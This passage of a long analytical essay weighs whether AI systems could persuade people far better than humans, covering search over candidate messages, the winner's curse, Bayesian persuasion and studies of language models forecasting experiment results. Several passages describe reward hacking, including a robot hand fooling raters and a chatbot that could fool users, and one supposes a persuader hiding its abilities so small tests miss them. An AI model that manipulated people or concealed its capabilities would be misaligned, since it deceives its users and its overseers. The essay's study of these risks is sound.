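One critic accepts the low ceiling for mass persuasion but rejects it for individuals. A few broad facts about a population are nearly enough to choose a single message for everybody, and campaigners can already collect these facts with polls. So although Chollet may be right that groups are easier to predict, an AI system has little room to do better than existing campaigns at persuading them. Individuals differ in far more ways, and many have left long records online. A politician giving a speech has to say the same thing to everyone, whereas a system could hold a different private conversation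 with each voter.

Another critic suggests imagining a system with the combined abilities of all effective persuaders. Suppose there are 20 types of persuader, each able to win over an independently drawn 5% of the population. About 64% of people (1 − 0.95^20) would be susceptible to at least one type, and a system that could play every type and knew which to use on each person would persuade all of them. A system that chose at random would persuade only 5% of the population. How far persuasion can improve may therefore depend on how well anyone can predict individual responses, which again raises the problem of opaque minds.

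### Targets adapt

Sceptics also expect any trick to stop working once people have seen enough of it. AI Impacts observes that if someone finds a pattern in financial market prices, someone will probably make money from it until the pattern goes away. Similarly, the first charity to use envelopes that look handwritten may do very well, but a few years later donors may throw such envelopes away unopened. Something similar may happen within a single experiment. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, quotes researchers whose participants may gradually have recognised patterns in an AI's messages and become more sceptical, though they offer this as only one possible explanation.

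Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* admits that adults are hard to convert, because they already hold beliefs that resist replacement. It says most religions have grown more through high birth rates, conquest or adoption than through conversion. But the post argues that an AI system would have advantages over human cult leaders, because a god that responds to prayers is easier to sell, and that if adults were still too difficult, the system could turn to children, as religions have done.

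People can adapt only to what they notice. If a charity sends every donor a different letter, donors can't easily spot the trick by comparing letters, although letters from one system may still share a recognisable style. A system that tracks responses can also detect when a technique is losing its effect and search for a new one. The outcome then depends on whether people learn to resist techniques faster than the system finds new ones, and neither side of the debate has settled this.

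### Can someone who knows the prediction always defeat it?

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about a person who adapts perfectly. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a *contrapredictive* person, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the available options. Suppose a donor can give £0, £10 or £20, and is willing to lose £30 to make the charity's forecast wrong. If the charity announces its forecast, she will give a different amount.

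The obvious solution is to keep the forecast secret. Scriven argued that this isn't always enough, because the donor may be able to work the forecast out for herself. His proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the charity's information correctly implies that she will give £10.
2. She has the same information and enough time to work through it, so she knows that the charity expects £10.
3. She wants to prove the charity wrong and is free to do so, so she gives £0 or £20.
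4. The prediction was therefore false, which contradicts step 1.

So the charity's information implies either a false prediction or none. Collecting more information doesn't help if the donor gets it too. A donor who can't repeat the charity's calculation can choose at random among her n options, which cuts the charity's chance of being right to 1/n.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, a 1966 reply by the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, both at Harvard, showed that Scriven's proof needs an unstated assumption that both sides can finish calculating. They called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it. The charity has to work out what the donor will do, including how she will try to work out its prediction, and she has to repeat all of that. The more either side calculates, the more the other has to. If the charity finishes and the donor runs out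 of time, she never learns the prediction and it comes true. If the charity can't finish, it can only guess. On their account, any person could be predicted by some possible predictor, but no predictor could predict every possible person. Giving the donor unlimited time doesn't rescue Scriven's conclusion, because against an equally unlimited predictor she might have to calculate forever.

Dorst's more recent paper, *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a simpler case, a device with a red light and a green light. The device takes in a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other one. No predictor can be right if the device receives its prediction, but a perfect predictor and the device can both exist if the device doesn't receive the prediction.

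A hidden response model is in this second position. The donor sees one letter. She doesn't know about the other 999 or their scores, and she couldn't repeat the calculation if she did. She probably doesn't want to defeat the charity's forecast either. Scriven noticed that hidden knowledge is limited because using it tends to reveal it, and he advised a predictor with secret data to wait until it could gain a great deal by using them. A persuader that followed this advice would not use its hidden knowledge in small matters, so tests on small matters would not reveal what it could do.

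Even a public prediction can come true if it concerns a group. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon, which works roughly as follows. Suppose 48% of voters favour a candidate, and each point by which a published poll puts her below 50% lowers her vote by 0.2 points, because supporters lose heart. A pollster who publishes 48% will be wrong, because she will get 47.6%. A pollster who publishes 47.5% will be right. Scriven answered that this works only because the pollster, unlike the voters, knows how they would have voted without a poll and how polls sway them, and that it can fail if many voters change sides as soon as a forecast passes 50%. Knowing how polls sway voters amounts to having a response model, so this result supports the proponents more than the sceptics.

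The donor's best defence may leave her easy to predict. If she decides every January which charities to support and ignores all their letters, a forecaster can predict her gifts almost perfectly, but no letter has any effect on her. The toaster buyer, by contrast, is hard to predict and easy to influence. So a system's success at forecasting what people do is weak evidence that it can change what they do.

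### The factual questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments could answer:

1. How accurately can a system predict the effects of messages that nobody has sent before, and does its accuracy rise as its general abilities improve?
2. How much of a person's response depends on things that someone could record in advance, and do those things change which message works best?
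3. How much does search gain when the response model is often wrong?
4. Do the messages that work best on simulated people also work best on real ones?
5. How many real conversations does a system need before it persuades well, and what do they cost?
6. How far can any persuader outdo skilled humans, and when AI systems win, do they win by understanding the listener or by supplying more facts faster?
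7. How soon do people notice a new technique, and how much of its effect remains once they do?

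## How much search adds at a given accuracy of prediction

A charity's response model will be wrong about many letters, but the charity can still gain by using it to search. Under the simplest assumptions, a short formula gives the expected effect of the letter the search selects. In this formula, adding more candidate letters soon makes little difference, while improving the model's accuracy continues to increase the effect.

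### The best of n candidates

Suppose the effects of all the letters the charity might write follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The response model gives each letter a score. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a letter's score lies above the average score. If effects and scores are jointly normal with correlation r, then each letter's effect is

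true effect = μ + σ × (r × z + √(1 − r²) × w)

Here w is a standard normal draw (a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that is independent of z and stands for everything about the letter that the model misses. The w term disappears when r = 1, so the scores rank the letters perfectly, and only w is left when r = 0.

The rest takes four steps:

1. The charity writes n letters independently and scores them, so their z values are n independent standard normal draws.
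2. It sends the letter with the highest z. Call the expected maximum of n standard normal draws e(n).
3. Choosing by z reveals nothing about w, so w averages 0 for the winner, as it does for any other letter.
4. The winner's expected true effect is therefore μ + r × σ × e(n).

The table shows this for letters that move people by 2 points on average (μ = 2), with a standard deviation of 1 point (σ = 1).

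| Letters scored (n) | e(n) | Effect with r = 0.3 | Effect with r = 0.6 | Effect with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.9 |

Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, because e(n) can never exceed √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly. At r = 0.3, going from 100 letters to 10,000 adds 0.4 points. Doubling r to 0.6 with only 100 letters adds 0.75. At r = 0.3, a charity would have to score about two million letters to do as well. Once a system can write a few hundred candidates, accuracy is the main limit on its persuasiveness, and writing faster adds little.

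Search with a poor model is still useful. At r = 0.3, the letter the model ranks best of 100 is worth 38% more than an average letter, and the other 99 take almost no effort to write. If a small advantage over competitors is enough, as *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues, a weak response model may provide it.

The spread σ matters as much as r. If σ were only a tenth of a point, a perfect model choosing among 10,000 letters would gain less than 0.4 points. The value of r also depends on which letters are in the pool. A model that can tell gibberish from sensible prose will have a high r on a pool that contains both, but it may be nearly useless for choosing among 100 competent letters, which are what a modern language model writes. The next section covers measurements of r, which mean little unless we know what messages the researchers compared.

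### The winner's curse

Suppose each of the model's scores, in points, is the letter's true effect plus random noise that averages zero. With σ = 1, an r of 0.3 gives the scores a standard deviation of 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points. The best of 100 letters then scores, on average, 2 + 3.3 × 2.51, or about 10.4 points, but its true effect averages about 2.8 points. The gap arises because the charity has picked the letter whose score was most likely to contain a large lucky error.

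Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind this. When true effects and noise are both normal, the expected true effect of a letter with a given score is

μ + (score − μ) × variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

The fraction of the winner's apparent lead over the average letter that is real equals r². With r = 0.3, only 9% of the 8.4-point lead is real.

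A charity that knew r could apply this correction and forecast 2.8 points from the start. It would still choose the same letter, because shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. So the winner's curse is mainly a danger to people who judge a persuasive system by its own forecasts, who might take 10.4 points as a sign of alarming power.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes two ways to measure the curse in randomised experiments, where it arises whenever an organisation tests several options and adopts the apparent best. One compares the winner's estimate with the true effect of the best option available, and the other compares it with the true effect of the option chosen. In the charity's case, the best of the 100 letters has a true effect of about 4.5 points. The winner's estimate is about 5.85 points above that and about 7.6 points above the true effect of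 the chosen letter. The difference, about 1.75 points, is what the charity loses by sending the chosen letter instead of the best one, and only better accuracy reduces that loss.

Checking the winning letter with a second model may fail as a precaution, and Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show why in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They studied algorithms that match refugees to cities to raise employment, and built a simulation, closely modelled on the real problem, in which no matching could do better than chance. The usual evaluation method uses a predictive model to fill in what would have happened to each refugee in another city. In the simulation, this method estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. All but two of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they found in one leading management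 journal relied on this kind of evaluation.

Bastani and colleagues also construct examples in which the false gain persists even though one model chooses the policy and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. The two models' random errors are independent, but they can share systematic errors. For example, standard training methods pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce, and both models will do this in the same places. Two simulated audiences that learned about donors from the same kinds of text could also share mistakes. Evaluating with real outcomes from people randomly assigned to receive the message avoids the problem.

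### Rare letters and repeated improvement

If the effects of letters are normally distributed, extremely persuasive letters practically don't exist. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, fewer than one letter in a quadrillion is worth 10 points or more. Some proponents expect weaknesses in human psychology that would instead produce a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very few messages have effects far outside the usual range.

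Suppose one letter in 1,000 is worth 30 points and the model, with the same noise as before, scores it at about 30. An ordinary letter almost never scores above 15, so a strong letter wins whenever the pool contains one. Suppose instead that one letter in 1,000 scores about 30 only because the model overrates some odd feature that has no effect on donors.

| Letters scored (n) | All letters ordinary | 1 in 1,000 is worth 30 points | 1 in 1,000 fools the model |
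|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

In the world with strong letters, search adds a great deal, the opposite of what the formula implies. In the world with misleading letters, the charity does best with 40 or 50 candidates, and a random letter would work better than the highest-scoring of 1,000. Yet the correlation between scores and effects over all letters is 0.39 in the first world and 0.27 in the second. A researcher who tested the model on a few hundred letters would probably see no rare ones and would measure 0.3 in both. We therefore can't use a correlation measured on ordinary messages to predict what happens when a system searches through many candidates.

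The strong letters help only if the model recognises them, which is doubtful when they rely on weaknesses that nobody has exploited before.

Search can also improve letters instead of drawing new ones at random. The charity might write ten letters, keep the best-scoring one, write ten variations on it, keep the best of those, and so on for ten rounds. Suppose r stays at 0.3 and the variations' effects spread around the original's with a standard deviation of half a point. The first round adds 0.46 points, as before, and each of the other nine adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.54, or 0.23. After 100 letters, the charity has one with an effect of about 4.5 points. Drawing 100 letters independently would have produced one with an effect of 2.8 points, and reaching 4.5 that way would have taken a perfect model.

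The gain now grows in proportion to the number of rounds. That can't continue for long, because it requires that the room for improvement never shrinks and that r never falls. The second condition is more doubtful, because every round takes the letter further from those the model was trained on, and each selection favours whatever the model scores too highly.

### Searching until the model fails

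The general problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao and colleagues tested this on *reward models*, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. A reward model is a response model in which the message is the chatbot's answer and the response is the person's approval.

Collecting enough human judgements for such an experiment is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the people. They had it judge pairs of answers and trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to predict its choices. The large model's score counted as the true one. They then had a language model write n answers to each question, picked the one that a small model liked best, and looked up its true score. As n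 increased, the true score rose and then fell. The curve fitted

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how far the selected answers are from what the language model would normally write, and it grows with n. The coefficients α and β depend on the small model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then checked it on n up to 60,000.

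The gain declines slowly as more answers are drawn at random. If it peaked at 100 answers, for example, the formula implies that it would take about five million to cancel it entirely. Increasing the small models' size or training data improved the results of search. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, the small models hardly did better than guessing.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because under the shrinkage formula a higher score always means an expected true effect that is at least slightly higher. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that hard search finds answers unlike any in the training data, where the small model's rules no longer hold. If longer answers were usually better in training, the small model learns to score them higher and keeps doing so past the point where length helps. A charity's model trained on data in which donors responded well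 to two-page letters might recommend a twenty-page letter.

The experiment also compared drawing answers at random with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step towards higher scores. At first, reinforcement learning raised the true score less for the same rise in the small model's score, but the true score later peaked higher than with random drawing before it also declined. This supports the idea that step-by-step improvement gets further than random drawing.

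These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and predicting another model may be easier than predicting people. Later work has largely kept the same design. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as the number of candidates grows, the expected true score either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best number of candidates, which they call the *hacking threshold*. Their method for finding it requires some messages whose true scores are known, so a persuader using it would first need results from real people.

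How much feedback limits the gain is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat selection as a choice among independent normal draws, as in the formula above, and prove that the gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the search effort, roughly ln n − 1 when the system picks the best of n responses. M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given request. More search helps only until K reaches a limit set by the training data, and going further takes far more feedback. If 2pM is 1,000, the gain from search is limited to about 3.7σ, and doubling that would require a 2pM of about a trillion.

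The proof assumes that comparing two messages reveals nothing about a third message that nobody has compared. For persuasion, this rules out by assumption premise 2's claim that a good world-model can predict the effects of new messages. The experiments are therefore more informative. Aouad and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 judgements from a much larger model, and tested them on new requests, with up to 8,192 answers to each. The best achievable gain rose about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but a straight line fitted badly. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the judgements. Aouad and colleagues leave human judges and effects that aren't normally distributed, both of which matter for persuasion, to future work.

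Accuracy can also collapse during the search. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model on legal questions with a reward that only approximated correctness. The reward rose while correctness stagnated, and the correlation between them stayed near zero. On 320 questions not used in training, the model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

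Retraining the response model on fresh feedback helps because the model learns about the strange messages that the search has found. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a retrained model for each, adds a gain proportional to the logarithm of k. They derived this from their formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining slows the decline but helps less each time. Retraining does not reduce ordinary noise, so the winner's curse remains.

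Goodhart's law limits a system that practises on a model of people, because searching too hard turns up messages that persuade the model but not the person. Other systems learn directly from people's approval, so the flaws they find and exploit can be in human judgement itself. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to fool the people rating it by looking as if it were grasping a ball. A chatbot that learns which answers please its users could end up fooling them with words in the same way.

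### A listener who knows the sender's strategy

So far the listener has been passive. If the listener is rational and knows how the sender chooses what to say, persuasion is limited even with a perfect response model and unlimited search. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt and chooses the investigation, but must by law report the full result honestly.

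The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that only half of those 60 are guilty, but that is enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%. If a rational judge expected the evidence to raise her belief in guilt on average, she would have raised it already, so her average belief after the investigation must equal the 30% she began with. She convicts only when she is at least 50% sure, so if she convicts a share q of defendants, 0.5 × q can't be more than 0.3, and q can't be more than 60%. A charity faces the same limit if its donors are 30% confident that a programme works and give once they reach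 50%. The charity can change what they do, but not their average belief across all the cases they consider possible.

Reaching the ceiling takes very accurate prediction, because the best investigation leaves the judge exactly on the border between convicting and acquitting. If the prosecutor assumes she needs to be 50% sure but she needs to be 60% sure, he gets no convictions instead of the 60% he expected. A cautious prosecutor could implicate only 20 innocent people per 100 defendants, which would satisfy either kind of judge but limit convictions to 50%. Robertson finds something similar for judges who dislike a wrongful conviction more than they like a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain, but only if he doesn't underestimate this aversion. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) looks at an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is.

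*Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) describes how persuading several people can make the search harder. If their choices don't affect one another, a persuader who sends private messages can solve a separate problem for each person. With a single public message, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best strategy in every case, unless every problem in NP can be solved fast. If people's choices affect one another, finding the best strategy is NP-hard in general, even with private messages. This gives some mathematical support to the idea that a machine's advantage lies in private conversation.

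Real listeners most clearly break the assumption that they know the sender's strategy. Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, covers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the investigation up to five times, with independent results, stopping as soon as one points to guilt, and reports only the last result. An innocent person has a (4/7)⁵, or about 6%, chance of escaping all five. A judge who believes that there was one investigation will convict about 96% of defendants, though every report she reads is genuine. Searching for the best message and showing the listener only that one has the same effect.

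Listeners may also misjudge how their sources relate to one another. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models a listener who knows how reliable each source is but wrongly treats them all as independent. Suppose a donor thinks a programme is equally likely to work or fail, and hears ten reports that are each right 60% of the time. A sender who wants to mislead her could arrange for all ten to be right one time in three and only four to be right the other two times, which keeps each report right 60% of the time. Two times in three, the donor would then see six wrong reports and four right ones, and become 69% confident in the wrong answer. With one report, the sender could make her that confident in the wrong answer only about one time in three. As the number of reports grows, the chance of misleading her approaches 100%.

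Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, because their sender controls every source, can use as many as needed, and faces a listener who suspects no coordination. It still shows how much the ceiling depends on what the listener knows. A donor who understood how the sender arranged the ten reports would learn the truth every time, since each pattern of reports occurs in only one of the two cases.

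The ceiling also depends on the two sides starting from the same beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016) finds that when they don't, under fairly mild conditions, a sender can gain for almost every pair of starting beliefs, even where shared beliefs would leave nothing to gain. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), language models acting as listeners didn't behave like the perfectly rational listeners in the theory, and the same persuader moved some models much further than others. A persuader that rehearsed on one of these models would learn the ways that model is irrational, which may differ from the ways a donor is.

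## Can machines predict which messages move people on average?

The gain from search depends on how large r is in practice. To measure r, researchers take messages already tested in randomised experiments and ask forecasters to predict each one's effect without seeing the results. The forecasters have included campaign professionals, ordinary people and language models. Few studies have tested how well they choose between new messages on one topic, which is the case the argument depends on.

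### How well people do

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked members of the public and professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict how well 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues would work. The professionals did badly, and according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), they were no better than laypeople.

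Many campaigns now test their adverts instead of relying on such guesses. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. Each experiment compared about four adverts on average.

Experts did better in a smaller study of messages about wearing masks. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages on Republicans and on Democrats. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All three groups expected larger effects than the experiment found, especially for Democrats, whom the messages hardly moved.

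Asking an audience which messages seem persuasive is not reliable either. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated many short messages about COVID-19, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on new participants. All four made people more willing to follow public health advice than no message did, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message. One promising message lost its advantage when the researchers tested it again about two weeks later.

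Some of this apparent lack of skill comes from error in the experiments, which only estimate each message's effect. Suppose the true effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. Half the variance in the estimates is then noise, and even a perfect forecaster's predictions would correlate with them at only about 0.71 (1/√2). So a low correlation on closely matched messages understates the forecaster's skill.

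### Forecasting an archive of experiments

Language models looked far better in the first large test. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) built an archive of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, simulate how such samples would respond to each experiment's materials. Its predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions.

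taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper article, reports on the version that appeared in the journal Nature in July 2026, which covers more than 119,000 people. GPT-4 usually got the direction of an effect right but made it about twice too large, as human forecasters also did. Doubling every effect leaves r unchanged, so it matters more that GPT-4 became much less accurate when it had to predict the results of 15 large studies with field experiments.

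Another 2024 study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, had a much less encouraging result. It measured how far written arguments moved real readers, and also had a language model score the arguments for persuasiveness. The model's scores did not track the human results. The task was closer to the charity's, since the aim was to find which of several competent arguments worked best. Most of the later archive studies tested an easier task.

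Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, re-ran 156 psychology and management experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. They also consistently overestimated the effect sizes. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker results where ethnicity or social norms were involved. These percentages are hard to convert into r. Journals mostly publish experiments that worked, so a forecaster who assumed every published treatment worked would also do well on main effects.

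Simple averages are a fairer comparison. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares language models with a method that predicts each study's result from a weighted average of other studies on the same intervention and outcome. The models seem to predict better, although the two methods were tested on different sets of studies. In the older set, the most useful single fact about a study typically explained only about a tenth of the variation in true effects, so simple rules leave a lot of room for improvement. However, these studies tested economic interventions rather than messages.

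### A failure on climate messages

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on an experiment that tried 11 ways of changing people's climate beliefs and behaviour. The experiment had 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models received each participant's profile and answered as that person. Li and Ji compared them with two ordinary regressions fitted to human answers.

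| | Average miss on a person's answer | Average miss on a treatment's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models predicted people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the messages' effects were about twice as large. Here too, being good at predicting what people do did not make the models equally good at predicting what a message changes.

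A charity with no test results could only check whether its model gives realistic answers. Li and Ji tested this approach by choosing the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a psychological theory about values and norms, reduced the average error in the estimated effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers would not reliably have found it.

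The models did worst at predicting action. Li and Ji rewrote three of the treatments to remove or reverse their persuasive force. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts of attitudes generally shifted in the right direction, but its forecasts of behaviour shifted without any consistent pattern. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in the simulated answers. The model seems to overestimate how closely action follows belief, which is a serious error for a charity that wants donations.

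These models were not the strongest available even when Li and Ji published, and a better one might close much of the gap. Training on experiments also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's answers were 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers. But this again measures how realistic the answers are, which Li and Ji found to be only weakly related to how accurately models predict effects.

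Because models exaggerate effects, some researchers propose using them mainly to rank interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are less precise than they look. A model may reliably separate a good intervention from a bad one but not the best from the third best, and only comparison with human data can show how precise its ranking is.

### Adding a theory of the listener

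Two papers from June 2026 try to improve simulated people by adding an explicit theory of how listeners change their minds.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, start from formulas that psychologists and economists use to describe imperfect reasoning. One of them, Grether's model, extends Bayes' rule with two exponents:

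odds after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A perfectly rational listener has α = β = 1. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hears testimony that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. A rational judge becomes 56% confident of guilt. A judge with β = 0.5 underreacts to the evidence, reaches only 43%, and acquits.

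Cheng and colleagues put rules like this into prompts and had language models act as the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Large models followed the rules, but small ones mostly did not. Training three small models on the rules reduced their error by an average of 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. The rules also supplied the correct answers in that test, so the models got better at following the rules, which doesn't show that they got better at predicting people.

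They tested the method against real verdicts in 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions. For each session, they estimated the judge's α and β from the verdicts and gave the values to the model. Among the stronger models, this matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than asking the model to play a persona. The comparison favours the formulas if they used the same verdicts for fitting and testing. Predicting how a court weighs a given body of evidence is also quite different from predicting which of several appeals would work best.

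In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people in the United States to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5. For about half of the participants whose ratings they grouped, agreement hardly changed. For the rest, it changed a lot early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back.

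Their simulated listener keeps a small network of related beliefs, each with a probability. The belief that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, supports the claim that social media are making people stupid. The simulation handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and works out which beliefs each one bears on.
2. A fixed rule nudges the probabilities of those beliefs, and the change spreads through the network.
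3. A language model writes the listener's reply to fit the new beliefs.

A language model acting as judge scored these simulated listeners 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulated listeners. But the network hardly improved predictions of what people did. On one claim, with 76 participants, its average error was 14.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, against 14.5 for two simpler simulations and 15.1 for a forecast based on another participant with similar starting beliefs. Moore and colleagues call this result a pilot signal.

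They also found a serious flaw in the simpler simulations. A persuader that only repeated that the claim was true (or false) moved their simulated listeners more than GPT-5 did. Among six competing persuaders, it came first with one simple simulation and second with the other, but last with the network. So a system that searched for the best message for a simple simulated listener might learn to repeat itself. The network corrects that mistake, but neither June paper measured whether its simulated people rank competing messages as real people do.

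### Three ways to overstate r

The 0.85 correlation from the archive of 70 experiments seems to conflict with the poor forecasts for competing messages. Three common problems can produce a high correlation even when a model lacks the predictive skill that the argument requires.

A model trained on much of the internet may have seen the paper that reports an experiment, and so be recalling the result instead of predicting it. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues checked this with experiments that had not yet been published, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.90. That is good evidence against simple recall. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict the effects of unfamiliar kinds of message, because its training data may have included similar experiments.

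**Predicting the topic instead of the message.** A forecaster can get a high r just by knowing which subjects move people most. Suppose a set of letters covers many causes, whose average effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the letters within each cause have a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that knows every cause's average but can't distinguish letters within a cause has an r of √(9/10), or 0.95. It would be useless to a charity that raises money only for wells, because r is 0 for that charity's letters. The COVID-19 messages show the same problem on a small scale, since it was possible to predict that a reminder would beat no message, but not which reminder would beat the standard one.

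**Pooling unlike studies.** Even studies of a single cause can measure different things. One might measure how much more a donor likes the charity after reading a letter, while another measures how much the letter changes her chance of giving, which is harder to shift.

| | True effects of three letters | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Study of liking | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Study of giving | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

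Within each study, the model ranks the letters exactly backwards (r = −1), so a charity that used it to choose a letter would always send the worst one. Over all six letters, r is 0.95, because the model correctly predicts that liking is easier to change than giving.

The 476 effects in the archive come from 70 experiments, so a single correlation over all of them mixes both kinds of knowledge. The relevant measure here is the correlation within each experiment, preferably in experiments that compare several messages on the same outcome.

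### Competing headlines for one article

The closest test to the charity's problem uses headlines. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers and recorded the clicks. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) compared only headlines that appeared with the same article, picture and opening paragraph, so a model could not score well just by knowing which subjects are popular. They trained models on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests.

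Their results are the share of pairs in which the model picked the headline that got more clicks. To convert such a share into r, we can use the assumption behind the selection formula, that scores and effects are jointly normal. For a randomly chosen pair,

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

But Jung and An did not choose pairs at random. From each test they took the pair whose click rates differed most clearly, and they dropped tests with no clear difference, which left 67% of them. These pairs are easier than most. Tests had about four headlines each, and the best and worst of four random normal draws lie 2.06 standard deviations apart on average. If the pairs had that gap,

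share correct = Φ(2.06 × r / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x.

| Predictor | Pairs correct | r if the pairs were random | r allowing for the easier pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
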